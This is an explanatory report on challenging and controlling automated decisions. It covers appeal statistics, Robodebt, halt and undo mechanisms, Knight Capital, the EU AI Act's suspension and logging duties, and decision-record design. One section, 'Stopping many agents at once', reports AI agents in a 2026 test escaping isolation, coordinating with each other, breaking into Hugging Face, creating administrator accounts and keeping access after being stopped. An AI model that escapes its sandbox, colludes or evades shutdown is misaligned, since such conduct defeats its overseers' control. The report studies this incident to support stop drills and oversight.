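Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, patients or doctors appealed about 115, and insurers overturned about 93 of those, or 81%. That rate can't be applied to all denials, because nobody appealed the other 885. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if those 885 were all right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

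People who appeal are more likely than those who don't to have a strong case, a determined doctor or a lot to lose. Some win because they send in a missing document, in which case the insurer may have read the original file correctly. Both effects suggest that the error rate among the other 885 is below 81%, but illness and lack of help keep people with good cases from appealing.

A random sample can settle the question. The inspector general of the US health department had experts re-examine 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. They found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, and insurers' practices may have changed since. Even so, 13% is far below 81%. If the rate still held, hundreds of thousands of denials a year would be wrong.

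A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in 2023 shows how easily people confuse the share of appeals that succeed with the share of decisions that are wrong. It alleges that software for predicting how long patients need care after leaving hospital has an error rate of over 90%, because patients won more than nine in ten of their appeals. The company denies that the software makes coverage decisions. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, appeals exposed errors in about two of every 1,000 denials, and the rest were upheld or never examined.

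The benefits office would have the same trouble with its figures. Suppose four people it rightly refused appeal along with the 17 it wrongly refused, and all four lose. The office then overturns 14 of 21 refusals, or 67%. Among the refusals that nobody appeals, about 8% are wrong. A manager who took 67% as the error rate might scrap a system that is usually right, while one who looked only at the number of successful appeals, 14 out of 10,000 claims, might think there was hardly a problem.

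### Robodebt: winning the appeal while the system carries on

Robodebt took the yearly income that employers had reported to the Australian tax office for each welfare recipient and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefit entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. If they had claimed benefits honestly while out of work, the calculation made it look as though they had concealed income.

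The scheme also left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old, even though its automated calculation was bound to fail for those with irregular work. If they didn't respond, the department could raise a debt from the average. Some had never received the letter because it went to an old address, according to the Royal Commission's report.

Many people who appealed won. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. His reasoning meant the method was unlawful for every debt that rested on averaging alone. As with the tribunal's earlier rulings, the department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. Because Carney's decision was not public, other recipients could not easily find out that someone had already won with the same argument.

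Individual corrections even helped delay a public ruling. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero, and the government then argued there was nothing left to decide. Victoria Legal Aid, which was running Masterton's case, brought another for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts based solely on averages.

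A class action followed. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission recommended that the department identify tribunal decisions with wider legal importance and bring them to its senior leaders' attention. It also recommended publishing first-level decisions. Under both reforms, a successful appeal would serve as evidence about other cases, although publication helps only people who look for the decision or have a lawyer who does.

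### Re-examining similar cases after one success

An office can go further and look for the other wrong refusals itself. Suppose 60 of these 170 happened because the software treats a one-off bonus as monthly income. Each of the 60 people has an 8% chance of appealing and winning (10% × 80%), so about five of them will get their money. If their appeals are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92⁶⁰, or more than 99%.

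That one success tells the office what to look for. Suppose it finds 200 refusals in the month's records in which a bonus affected the income figure. Re-examining them at 12 minutes each takes 40 hours and costs $1,200 at $30 an hour. If the search finds all 60 wrong refusals and caseworkers who know about the fault recognise every one, the results compare like this:

| | Individual appeals only | With re-examination |
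|---|---|---|
| Corrected refusals caused by the bonus fault | About 5 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Other corrected refusals | About 9 of 110 | About 9 of 110 |
| Total | About 14 of 170 | About 69 of 170 |

If the fault had existed for a year, the office could find about 720 people this way. It would also stop refusing more people because of the fault once the supplier had repaired the software.

Re-examination works less well for rare faults. If a fault affects only three people a month, the chance that one of them appeals and wins is about 22% each month, so the fault could go unnoticed for some time. Re-examination also does little about facts missing from the files. If a claimant wins by proving they have a child the office had no record of, the office can't search its records for other claimants with unrecorded children. It could write to every refused claimant and ask, but that is slower and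 depends on people replying.

The office should re-examine similar refusals rather than reverse them automatically, because some may be right for other reasons, as 140 of the 200 were in the bonus example. It should also not use the review to cut anyone's existing award, because people will be less willing to appeal if doing so could cost them or their neighbours money.

To start the process, someone has to record why each appeal succeeded. If the entry reads "bonus counted as monthly income" rather than just "refusal overturned", the office can search for the same error in other decisions, as long as the decision records contain the income figures the software used.

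### Individual rights or collective challenge?

The best argument for individual rights is that the affected person often knows something nobody else does. No regulator can tell from a benefits file that the claimant has a second child or that her employer misreported her pay. With a right of her own, she also does not have to wait for an official to take up her case. In SCHUFA, the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse had rejected OQ's complaint, and the case reached the EU Court only because she could challenge that rejection in court. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law also shows the risk of relying on a regulator alone.

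Individual rights are hardest to use for people with little time and money. CK had to pursue a case for years over a €10 phone contract. Few people would do that, and an organisation can settle with those who do and leave its system unchanged, as happened in Robodebt. Some wrongs are also hard to see in a single case. An applicant can't tell from her rejection letter that the software rejects women more often than equally qualified men. A regulator, a union or a court hearing a class action can demand the figures for all applicants, and a ruling against the system also protects people who never knew they had a claim.

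In the EU, Article 80 of the GDPR lets people ask a non-profit organisation to act for them, and member states may allow such organisations to act without being asked. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the authority that supervises AI products, whether or not the decision affected them.

Collective challenges also rely on evidence that people obtain through their individual rights. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers used GDPR access requests to defend their rights as workers. One driver's data may show little, but a union that collects data from several hundred drivers can compare how they were treated. Turki also cites a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken workers' data rights. Limits on access requests can therefore damage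 collective cases even if the rules on collective action stay the same.

The choice of route should depend on what caused the error. Where a fact is missing, the claimant is usually the only person who can supply it, so the office should spend its money on clear letters, help with appeals and reviewers who can consider new evidence. Where the rule or the software is wrong, one claimant's proof should be enough for the office to review all 60 cases, and a regulator or court needs the power to order that review if the office refuses.

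## Stopping a system and undoing what it has done

While the benefits office re-examines the refusals in which a bonus distorted the income figure, its software keeps making the same mistake. It wrongly refuses another 60 people each month until somebody stops it. The office could stop a single refusal, all refusals involving a bonus, or the whole system, and each choice affects different people.

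### Five ways to stop

| Stop | Who needs the authority | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel one action | The caseworker or supervisor on duty | Everything else, including the fault behind the action |
| Suspend one type of action | The team manager or shift supervisor | Other types of action, and instructions already sent |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | The engineer on call | The agent program, and any access it has by another route |
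| Halt the system | The engineer on call or the head of operations, without a second approval | Queued payments, scheduled jobs, and other systems acting on its earlier output |
| Withdraw the system from use | The senior manager responsible for the service | The effects of its past decisions, and any copies elsewhere |

A caseworker who cancels one refusal involving a bonus will meet the same mistake in a later file. Suspending all such refusals prevents that and lets the other decisions go out. If the office already has a gate, it only needs to add a rule. The refund company could similarly suspend refunds while its agent keeps answering customers' questions. It should first check what else the agent can give away, because an agent that can't pay refunds may start offering store credit.

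After someone revokes the refund agent's credentials, the payment system rejects the agent's requests, but the agent keeps running and may promise customers money it can't send. Some systems issue temporary passes that work until they expire, even if someone has revoked the credentials. If a pass lasts ten minutes, the refund agent could pay out another $4,000 after the revocation, and if it lasts a day, the revocation achieves very little. Guidance published in New Business recommends giving agents only the access they need, and only for as long as they need it.

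Halting the system stops the agent program but not the work it has already passed on. If the agent queued 50 refunds in the payment system at 11:55 and a supervisor halts it at noon, the refunds still go out unless someone also freezes the queue. Another agent that received a task from it will also keep working. Whoever halts the agent therefore needs a list of the connected services and the power to stop them.

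Withdrawal takes longer, because the organisation needs a replacement and may have a contract to end. It also does not undo harm the system has already done. The Australian government stopped raising debts from averaged income under Robodebt in November 2019, but this did not in itself repay anyone.

Someone who is on duty whenever the system runs should have the authority to halt it, even though that person will sometimes be wrong. Suppose only one in ten alarms about the refund agent is real, and the supervisor halts the agent for half an hour each time. Ten halts would delay 2,700 genuine refunds by up to half an hour, which most customers would hardly notice, and prevent 300 wrong ones worth $12,000. Restarting should need a more senior person's approval, because it exposes people to the fault again if nobody has found the cause.

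### When halting does harm

A safe state is one in which stopping does not itself cause harm, and what qualifies depends on the system. Pausing payments for an hour or two is usually safe for the refund agent but not for the benefits office.

The office decides about 2,300 claims a week, about 1,900 of them from people entitled to the benefit. Halting the software for a week to deal with the bonus fault would prevent 14 wrong refusals but leave those 1,900 people waiting for money. Suspending only the refusals that involve a bonus would hold up about 47 files, which caseworkers could review in less than ten hours.

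Some faults leave no choice. If the software began mixing up claimants' records, the office couldn't trust any of its output and would have to halt it completely. It would then need a fallback:

- People already receiving a benefit keep getting the last amount the office verified.
- New claimants who pass a few simple checks get a provisional payment.
- No refusal goes out.
- Caseworkers decide the most urgent claims by hand.

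This protects claimants but costs the office money. If everyone who claimed that week received a provisional $500, the office would pay out nearly $1.2 million, including about $210,000 to some 420 people who weren't entitled to it. The office could ask for that money back, but many of those people would be poor and would have spent it. It could also make smaller provisional payments, or accept the $210,000 as a loss caused by the failure. Someone has to choose between these options beforehand, and also settle the office's legal power to make provisional payments.

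The fallback must also work without the software it replaces. A plan to continue existing payments fails if the only list of recipients is stored in the halted system, so the office should keep a separate copy of the latest verified payment file and practise paying from it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Finance has the longest experience of stopping automated decisions quickly, and its best-documented failure happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

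In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an old on/off setting, which switched on the old function on the missed server. The function never registered that an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had not retested the rest. It therefore kept sending more orders.

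On 1 August, 212 customer orders triggered the fault. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the disused function, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior staff saw large positions building up when trading began, and most of the 45 minutes was spent working out what was wrong while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which made matters worse because new orders then triggered the old function on those servers too.

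The SEC found that Knight lacked several controls that could have ended the episode sooner:

- **A comparison of orders in and orders out.** Nothing checked the millions of orders leaving the system against the few that had entered it.
- **A limit that could block orders.** The account where the unexplained trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that level could have acted almost at once.
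- **A monitor that raised the alarm.** Knight's main risk screen showed trades only after they had happened and did not display the limits. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.
- **A rule for disconnecting.** Technology staff had no clear guidance on when to cut a malfunctioning system off from the market.

Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, so it knew how to build one, but it hadn't considered what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. An incident the previous October should have prompted it to do so. Staff had accidentally used data from a weekend recovery test in live trading, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that particular problem without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders too.

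Disconnecting could not undo the trades Knight had already made. The firm still owned shares it didn't want and owed shares it didn't have, and their prices could move against it. A trading firm's safe state must therefore include a plan for the positions that remain after the orders stop.

### The US market access rule

Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The rule requires controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also be reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, such as those that fall outside set limits on price or size or appear to be duplicates. Because many small orders can do as much damage as one large one, the price and size limits have to apply over short periods as well as to each order.

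This requirement is far more direct than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. A broker can't comply by recording "erroneous orders" in a risk register and assigning the risk to a manager, because the control has to stop the order before it reaches the market. The refund company's hourly limit already works like the first part of the rule, and the company could copy the second part by comparing refunds with requests. If 600 customers ask for a refund and the agent sends 900, the gate can stop the agent.

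The rule did not prevent the Knight failure, although it had applied to the firm for a year. Knight had assessed its compliance mainly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the required annual certificate, which mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC held that certifying the existence of processes is not the same as certifying that the controls comply. A legal duty to block bad orders can thus produce only paperwork if nobody tests whether the controls block them.

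Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had lost. Brokers have a strong reason to build these controls even without a penalty, because a runaway system spends their own money. A benefits office isn't harmed by its own wrongful refusals, so it needs more outside pressure than a broker does.

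### Stopping many agents at once

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records when staff decided to stop things and when they decided not to.

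| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to the test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A new alert goes off |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Staff begin stopping the running tests |
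| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new launches of the test |
| 23 July | OpenAI has reports that all work using the model family is shut down |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another version of the model that it had since found |

A stop on 27 June might have prevented the break-in two weeks later. The staff on call could see unusual activity but could not tell what it would lead to. OpenAI accepts with hindsight that early signals could have triggered a quicker response. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI had repaired the service the agents had used, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the agents were working together. Agents reached the internet the day after the restart.

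Stopping a system quickly depends on knowing which system is responsible. On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stop. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. Someone had to work out that the alert concerned the test, just as Knight's staff had to find the source of their orders.

Besides ending the running tests, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to pass messages. The account from that afternoon remained in place for more than seven hours after the stop began. Earlier agents had left material in shared storage that let later ones regain administrator access. An organisation that revokes only the credentials it issued can therefore miss access that the agents obtained for themselves.

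The model version found on 29 July supports the case for inventories, because a stop order can only cover systems that somebody knows about.

OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests across the company by workload, agent or type of test. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if alerted staff don't respond in time, and is clarifying who may pause activity and who may approve a restart. These are still plans, and the incident offers no evidence of how well they will work. The automatic stop is the most useful idea for other organisations because it doesn't depend on someone answering the alert. If a refund supervisor doesn't acknowledge an alert within five minutes, for example, the gate could hold every refund until someone does.

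Automatic stops can also do damage, so an organisation has to choose which to allow. Network defenders face the same problem, because an automated response to an attack may break something the business needs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber threats, advises them to estimate how risky each response is and automate the safest first, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. By that reasoning, the refund company can let software hold payments on suspicion, while the benefits office should let software block refusals but leave a full halt to a person.

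### The NCSC's advice and stand-down drills

On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC published interim advice for organizations that build or run agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace this advice. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC advises that an organization should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt its agents immediately when it detects an incident or someone reports one.

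The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell whose agent they are dealing with. This can help get an agent stopped sooner, because the victim may notice a problem before the operator does. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. If the agents' traffic had carried OpenAI's name and a contact address, Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI to stop them days earlier. Agents that evade controls may also drop the label, so labelling helps most with ordinary faults.

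Earlier NCSC guidance says that teams should decide who can stop an agent before they deploy it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The text in New Business adds that these people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Incentives are easy to overlook. For example, a supervisor who halts refunds over a false alarm will hear complaints about 300 delayed customers, but can blame the software for any wrong refunds if they wait.

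Professional Security quotes Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx as saying that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". Checkmarx sells software security products, but the 45 minutes Knight took to stop its faulty trading system supports his point.

None of this shows that a particular stop works. Homeland Security News Wire proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. It recommends withholding all system access until agents have passed, and running the drill while they are working as a team, because testing them one at a time would not reveal whether one agent picks up another's unfinished task.

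In such a drill, the refund company should check the payment system, because an agent's reply that it has stopped doesn't prove that it has. The company could start 20 agents on test orders, halt them all at 10:00, and check at 10:01, 10:10 and 11:00 whether any refunds have gone out since. The later checks would catch queued payments and temporary passes that had not expired. The company should keep the drill away from real customers' money and remove the test data afterwards, since Knight lost its $7.5 million because staff forgot to do so.

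### Who would trigger a suspension under the AI Act?

Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act will require deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to consider that using it according to its instructions may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority that supervises AI products without undue delay. The duty will apply to benefits systems from December 2027, but it will not apply to the refund agent.

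"Reason to consider" is a lower bar than proof. A department that had lost a series of tribunal cases over its method, as Australia's did in Robodebt, would struggle to argue that it had no such reason. But not every error counts, because the Act borrows its idea of risk from EU product law, which asks whether the potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. An office could argue that any benefits system makes some mistakes, and the Act sets no numerical limit on how many are acceptable.

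The duty falls on the organisation, and the article names nobody inside it. At the benefits office, the caseworkers, the data team and the head of claims could each reasonably wait for someone else to act. A caseworker might see two bonus errors in a week without knowing that there are dozens. The data team might see the error rate rise without knowing why. The head of claims could combine what they know, but would also have to answer for the backlog that a suspension causes.

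A written trigger makes it harder to delay a suspension. For example, the office could adopt a rule that suspends all similar refusals when an appeal succeeds for a reason that might affect other people. The team manager would impose the suspension the same day. The head of claims would then have one working day to decide whether the whole system presents a risk and whether the office must notify the authority. The suspension would stay in place if the head of claims made no decision by then.

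The fewer successful appeals it takes to set off the trigger, the sooner the office reacts. About five people a month win an appeal over the bonus fault. If one success is enough, the office reacts after about six days on average, by which time the software has wrongly refused 12 people. If it takes three, the office reacts after about 19 days and 37 wrong refusals. The time taken to decide each appeal adds to these delays. A trigger of one will cause more false alarms, but a false alarm only holds up some refusals for review.

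Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend the system, not just the faulty type of decision. An office that blocks bonus refusals but keeps the software running could reasonably argue that the rest of the system no longer presents a risk. But the article doesn't provide for a partial suspension, and an authority might disagree. The office should therefore have its fallback payments ready even if it expects to block only the refusals.

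### Ways to undo an action

Stopping a system protects people it has not yet affected, but those it has already affected depend on having its decisions reversed. How well reversal works is mostly determined before anything goes wrong.

#### Holds

Cancelling a payment before it is sent is more reliable than trying to reverse it afterwards. With a hold, the company accepts an instruction but waits before carrying it out, so it can still cancel. Banks do this when they delay an unusual transfer to check it with the customer.

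A delay helps only while the person who wants to withdraw still has the right to. In US share trading, for example, settlement, when the shares and money change hands, normally comes one business day after the parties agree a trade. The trade already binds both sides during that gap, so a buyer who has made a mistake can't simply cancel. A refund hold must therefore come before the company commits itself to the payment.

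#### Versioned data

A system that keeps versions saves the old copy of a record whenever someone changes it. If an agent overwrites 5,000 customer addresses, staff can restore the earlier ones. Deletion can be reversible too, if the system hides a file for 30 days before erasing it. The agent must not have permission to erase the old versions, or one bad instruction could destroy both the current records and the saved copies.

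Restoring the whole database to its state at noon would wipe out every genuine change made since. To undo only the agent's changes, staff need a log that separates them from everyone else's. Restoring an address also doesn't bring back a letter that has already gone to the wrong house.

#### Compensating transactions

When nobody can cancel an action, a second action may offset it. Engineers call this a compensating transaction. For example, a benefits office pays arrears after wrongly refusing a claim, or a company charges a customer $40 to recover a mistaken refund. Both the original action and the correction stay on the record.

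Compensation often depends on other people. Suppose the company writes to 250 customers who each received $40 by mistake, and 60% of them pay it back. The company recovers $6,000 and loses $4,000. At five minutes a customer and $30 an hour, the work costs about $625 more. Some customers will have spent the money in good faith, and a few may have been owed it, so the company needs to check before it charges anyone.

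The offsetting action can also be expensive. Knight could get rid of its unwanted shares only by trading again, at whatever prices it could get. It also could not compensate everyone its orders had affected. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

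#### Effects that nobody can undo

Some actions can't be undone. A company can change a leaked password, but it can't make someone forget a leaked medical record. A claimant accused of fraud may lose a job before the office withdraws the accusation.

Other actions are irreversible only because of how someone set up the permissions. Australia's cyber security agency, the ASD (2026), notes that the gym-booking assistant could not put the other customer back on the waiting list. The gym's own staff could presumably have done so if they had known. Before giving an agent permission to take an action, a company should check who can reverse it and how that person would learn that they need to. If nobody can reverse it, the action needs a check beforehand, because stopping the agent afterwards will not undo it.

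### What a one-hour hold does for the refund company

Suppose a faulty software update makes the refund agent pay the wrong customers. It still sends ten refunds a minute at an average of $40, so neither the number nor the total looks unusual, and the hourly limit doesn't stop it. A supervisor takes 20 minutes to notice and five more to stop the agent. By then it has sent 250 wrong refunds, totaling $10,000.

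The payment system in this example lets the company cancel a refund within 30 minutes. At one minute per cancellation, a single supervisor could cancel only about 30 before the deadline passed for the rest. The company would still lose about $8,800 unless it could cancel them all at once.

If the company holds every refund for an hour before paying it, the oldest wrong refund has been waiting for only 25 minutes when the supervisor stops the agent. All 250 are recoverable. The hold fails, however, when a fault takes longer to notice:

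| | Noticed after 20 minutes | Noticed after 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds by the time of the stop | 250 | 950 |
| Loss without a hold | $10,000 | $38,000 |
| Loss with a one-hour hold | $0 | $14,000 |

The stop also has to block the release of held payments. If the supervisor halts only the agent, the payment software will release the 250 wrong refunds on schedule over the following hour. Waiting refunds will also go out unsupervised if the agent finishes at six o'clock and the supervisor goes home with an hour's worth still on hold. The company should release held payments only while someone is on duty.

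Once the hold is frozen, it contains 600 refunds, 350 of which date from before the fault and are probably fine. If the company knows when the update went in, it can release the 350 and check only the other 250. If it doesn't, somebody has to check all 600, which takes 20 hours at two minutes each.

This protection delays refunds by an hour for the 6,000 people who get one each day, and at busy times the company is holding $24,000 of their money. At an interest rate of 5% a year, customers lose only about $1.40 a day in total. An hour also makes little difference to a card refund that takes several days to arrive. It matters more to someone who expected an instant payment and needs the $40 to buy a replacement that day.

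The value of the hold depends on how often such faults occur. If there is one a year, the hold saves $10,000 and delays about 2.2 million refunds, which is less than half a cent saved for each hour a customer waits. That is poor value if customers mind the delay even slightly. The company could instead use the hold only on the day after each software update. With one update a month, this would delay 72,000 refunds a year and save about 14 cents for each, provided that an update caused the fault and the fault appeared that day.

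## Recording decisions and testing the controls

The refund company and the benefits office both need decision records, which store the inputs, system version, rules, output, steps taken by people and outcome of each decision. After a faulty update, the company can identify the incorrect refunds only if it knows which software version issued each one. The office can find other refusals caused by a bonus only if it kept the income figures.

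### The fields of a decision record

Suppose a claimant earned $1,840 in March and also received a one-off bonus of $300. The monthly income limit is $2,000. The software counts the bonus as regular pay and refuses her claim. Her record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Reviewer's question | Claimant's question | Investigator's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | March income $2,140, from the payroll file of 3 April | Does the payslip agree? | Which figure should I dispute? | Which other claims included a bonus? |
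| System version | Eligibility software 4.2, with its settings | Does this version have known faults? | Did a faulty version decide my claim? | When did the fault begin? |
| Rules | Income limit $2,000, in force since 1 January | Is this the right limit? | What condition did I fail? | Did the software apply the regulations correctly? |
| Output | "Refuse: income over limit" | What am I confirming? | Why did the office refuse me? | How common is this reason? |
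| Human steps | Caseworker opened the claim form at 10:02 and confirmed at 10:14; did not open the payslip | Has anyone checked the income? | Did a person consider my claim? | Could the review have caught the error? |
| Outcome | Notice sent 16 April; appeal won 20 May, "bonus counted as monthly income"; arrears paid 23 May | Has the notice gone out? | Has the office paid what it owes? | How long did the remedy take? |

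The entry for human steps shows which documents the caseworker opened. Without it, a 12-minute review can look thorough even if the caseworker never opened the payslip.

Ordinary logs are weakest at recording outcomes. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for heads of corporate security, recommends recording most of the other fields, including the model version, the data the system accessed and any human intervention. Its last item is whether an action succeeded or failed, but a wrongful refusal would count as a success under that item if the notice went out on time.

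The guide also recommends recording the model's reasoning, but that can't replace the income figure and the rule, because the stated reasons may be false.

For the refund agent, the record should also include the agent's identity, any approval and the gate's verdict. Koch and Wellbrock point out that when a company claims to have a guardrail, its users may need evidence that the guardrail ran before the action. For example, a verdict timestamped one second after the payment shows that the guardrail ran too late.

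### Why a log of events may not be enough

An event log for the same claim might contain only this:

```
10:01:14  claim 4471 received
10:01:15  income lookup completed
10:01:16  output: refuse
10:01:17  file sent to review queue
```

The log shows that the software completed its steps in order, but not what income it found. An investigator might rerun the claim in June and get "award", but by then the employer may have corrected the payroll file, the supplier may have updated the software, or the government may have raised the limit. The new result doesn't show which change made the difference, or whether the April refusal was wrong.

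The office therefore has to save the data that the software retrieved, or keep old versions of the database. A digital fingerprint of the data would show that something had changed but could not recover the earlier figure. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract should specify how long the supplier will keep old versions of it available.

Even an exact copy of the system and its inputs may not reproduce the decision. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, identical runs five months apart disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. At that rate, about 56 of the office's 2,000 refusals would come out differently on a second run. A new run is evidence only of how the system behaves now, so it can't replace the stored output as evidence of what the system decided in April.

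Records matter most for rules that software can't reliably apply before an action takes effect. Koch and Wellbrock recommend relying on audits for these rules if people can reconstruct the evidence later. One example is a rule against refusing one group more often than another with similar claims. If the office hasn't kept the facts needed to compare the groups, it can neither enforce the rule nor audit compliance with it.

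### Article 12 and the draft logging standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer in use. The article will apply to benefits systems from December 2027. It is stricter than the event-log control in ISO/IEC 42001, which an organisation can justify leaving out.

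None of these purposes is to help a claimant contest a refusal. The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. If the benefits software already had the bonus fault when the supplier sold it, the logs could show that the system was working as sold.

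Article 12 requires much more specific logs for remote biometric identification. They must record the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Such a log is close to a decision record, but the article requires nothing as detailed for benefits, credit or hiring.

The draft would still help the benefits office in two ways. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so a system could log a missed review as well as a completed one. Where a possible harm is irreversible, the logs also have to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take months in the case of a lost tenancy.

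The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side of logging. In the draft that CEN-CENELEC circulated in November 2025, a log entry can contain a time, a source, a type of event, the data and a severity level. A human override can be recorded as an entry. The organisation chooses which events to log according to risk. The draft includes "user redress" among the objectives that should guide logging, but only as an example in a recommendation.

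The draft also acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. For example, the office might not think to record whether an income figure included a bonus, but if it keeps the underlying payroll entry, it can still look for faults that nobody predicted.

Suppliers would have to document what the system does when the log runs out of memory. For the benefits software, the safest option is to hold back any refusal it can't record.

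Neither standard is finished. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. Portail Qualité still listed both as under development in July. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before Article 12 starts to apply to benefits systems.

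According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will check each standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal, so publishing a standard won't by itself give providers a presumption of conformity. For now, a provider designing its logs has to work from Article 12 itself and treat the draft standards as guidance that may change.

### What AIREP can prove about a control

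AIREP, the experimental protocol that keeps separate records of each stage, is more precise about individual actions than either draft standard. If a supervising program blocks a $40 refund, the four records could establish the following:

| Record | What it reports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The program chose to block the refund, and on what stated basis | Whether it sent the instruction |
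| Control | The program sent the instruction, or the payment gateway received it | Whether the gateway obeyed |
| Execution | The gateway suppressed the payment | Whether the money stayed in the account |
| Effect | An observer checked the account and found no payment | Whether blocking the refund was right |

An effect record also indicates whether the observer is independent of whoever carried out the action, because independent evidence is stronger. For example, a bank statement showing no payment is better evidence than a second message from the gateway.

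If there is no record of receipt, AIREP's comparison software reports the evidence as missing and does not assume that delivery failed. The software can't detect refunds that have no AIREP records at all. To find those, the company has to compare its AIREP records with the bank's list of payments.

AIREP has three levels of assurance. At the lowest, each record contains a fingerprint of its own contents and of the record before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. But someone who controls the whole log could write a new, consistent chain. The middle level therefore requires a digital signature that the verifier has linked to a known producer. At the highest level, an independent witness also signs the latest position in the chain, which exposes any later removal of records from the end. A dishonest witness could still sign two versions for two audiences, and records at any level could still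 contain false reports.

Abak also notes that the protocol can identify the rule behind a decision without keeping the version in force at the time. An office that uses the protocol should store the text of that version as well.

Outside testing is limited. One independent developer built software that produces records for an older version of AIREP. Another built a verifier for the newer version, and it matched the expected results in 17 of 18 cases; the project attributes the mismatch to a mistake in the expected result. Since the two used different versions, nobody has yet shown that independently built producers and verifiers work together. Abak has also not measured the protocol's speed or how much storage it needs.

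### Privacy and retention

A good decision record contains the information that people most want kept private, such as income, illness and family circumstances. The office would create 120,000 of these records a year. A leak could harm every claimant, including those whose claims the office decided correctly.

Replacing the data with fingerprints gives limited protection because, as Abak warns, anyone can test guesses against the fingerprint of a predictable value. If monthly income is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $10,000, there are only 10,001 possibilities, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. The office also needs encryption and access controls.

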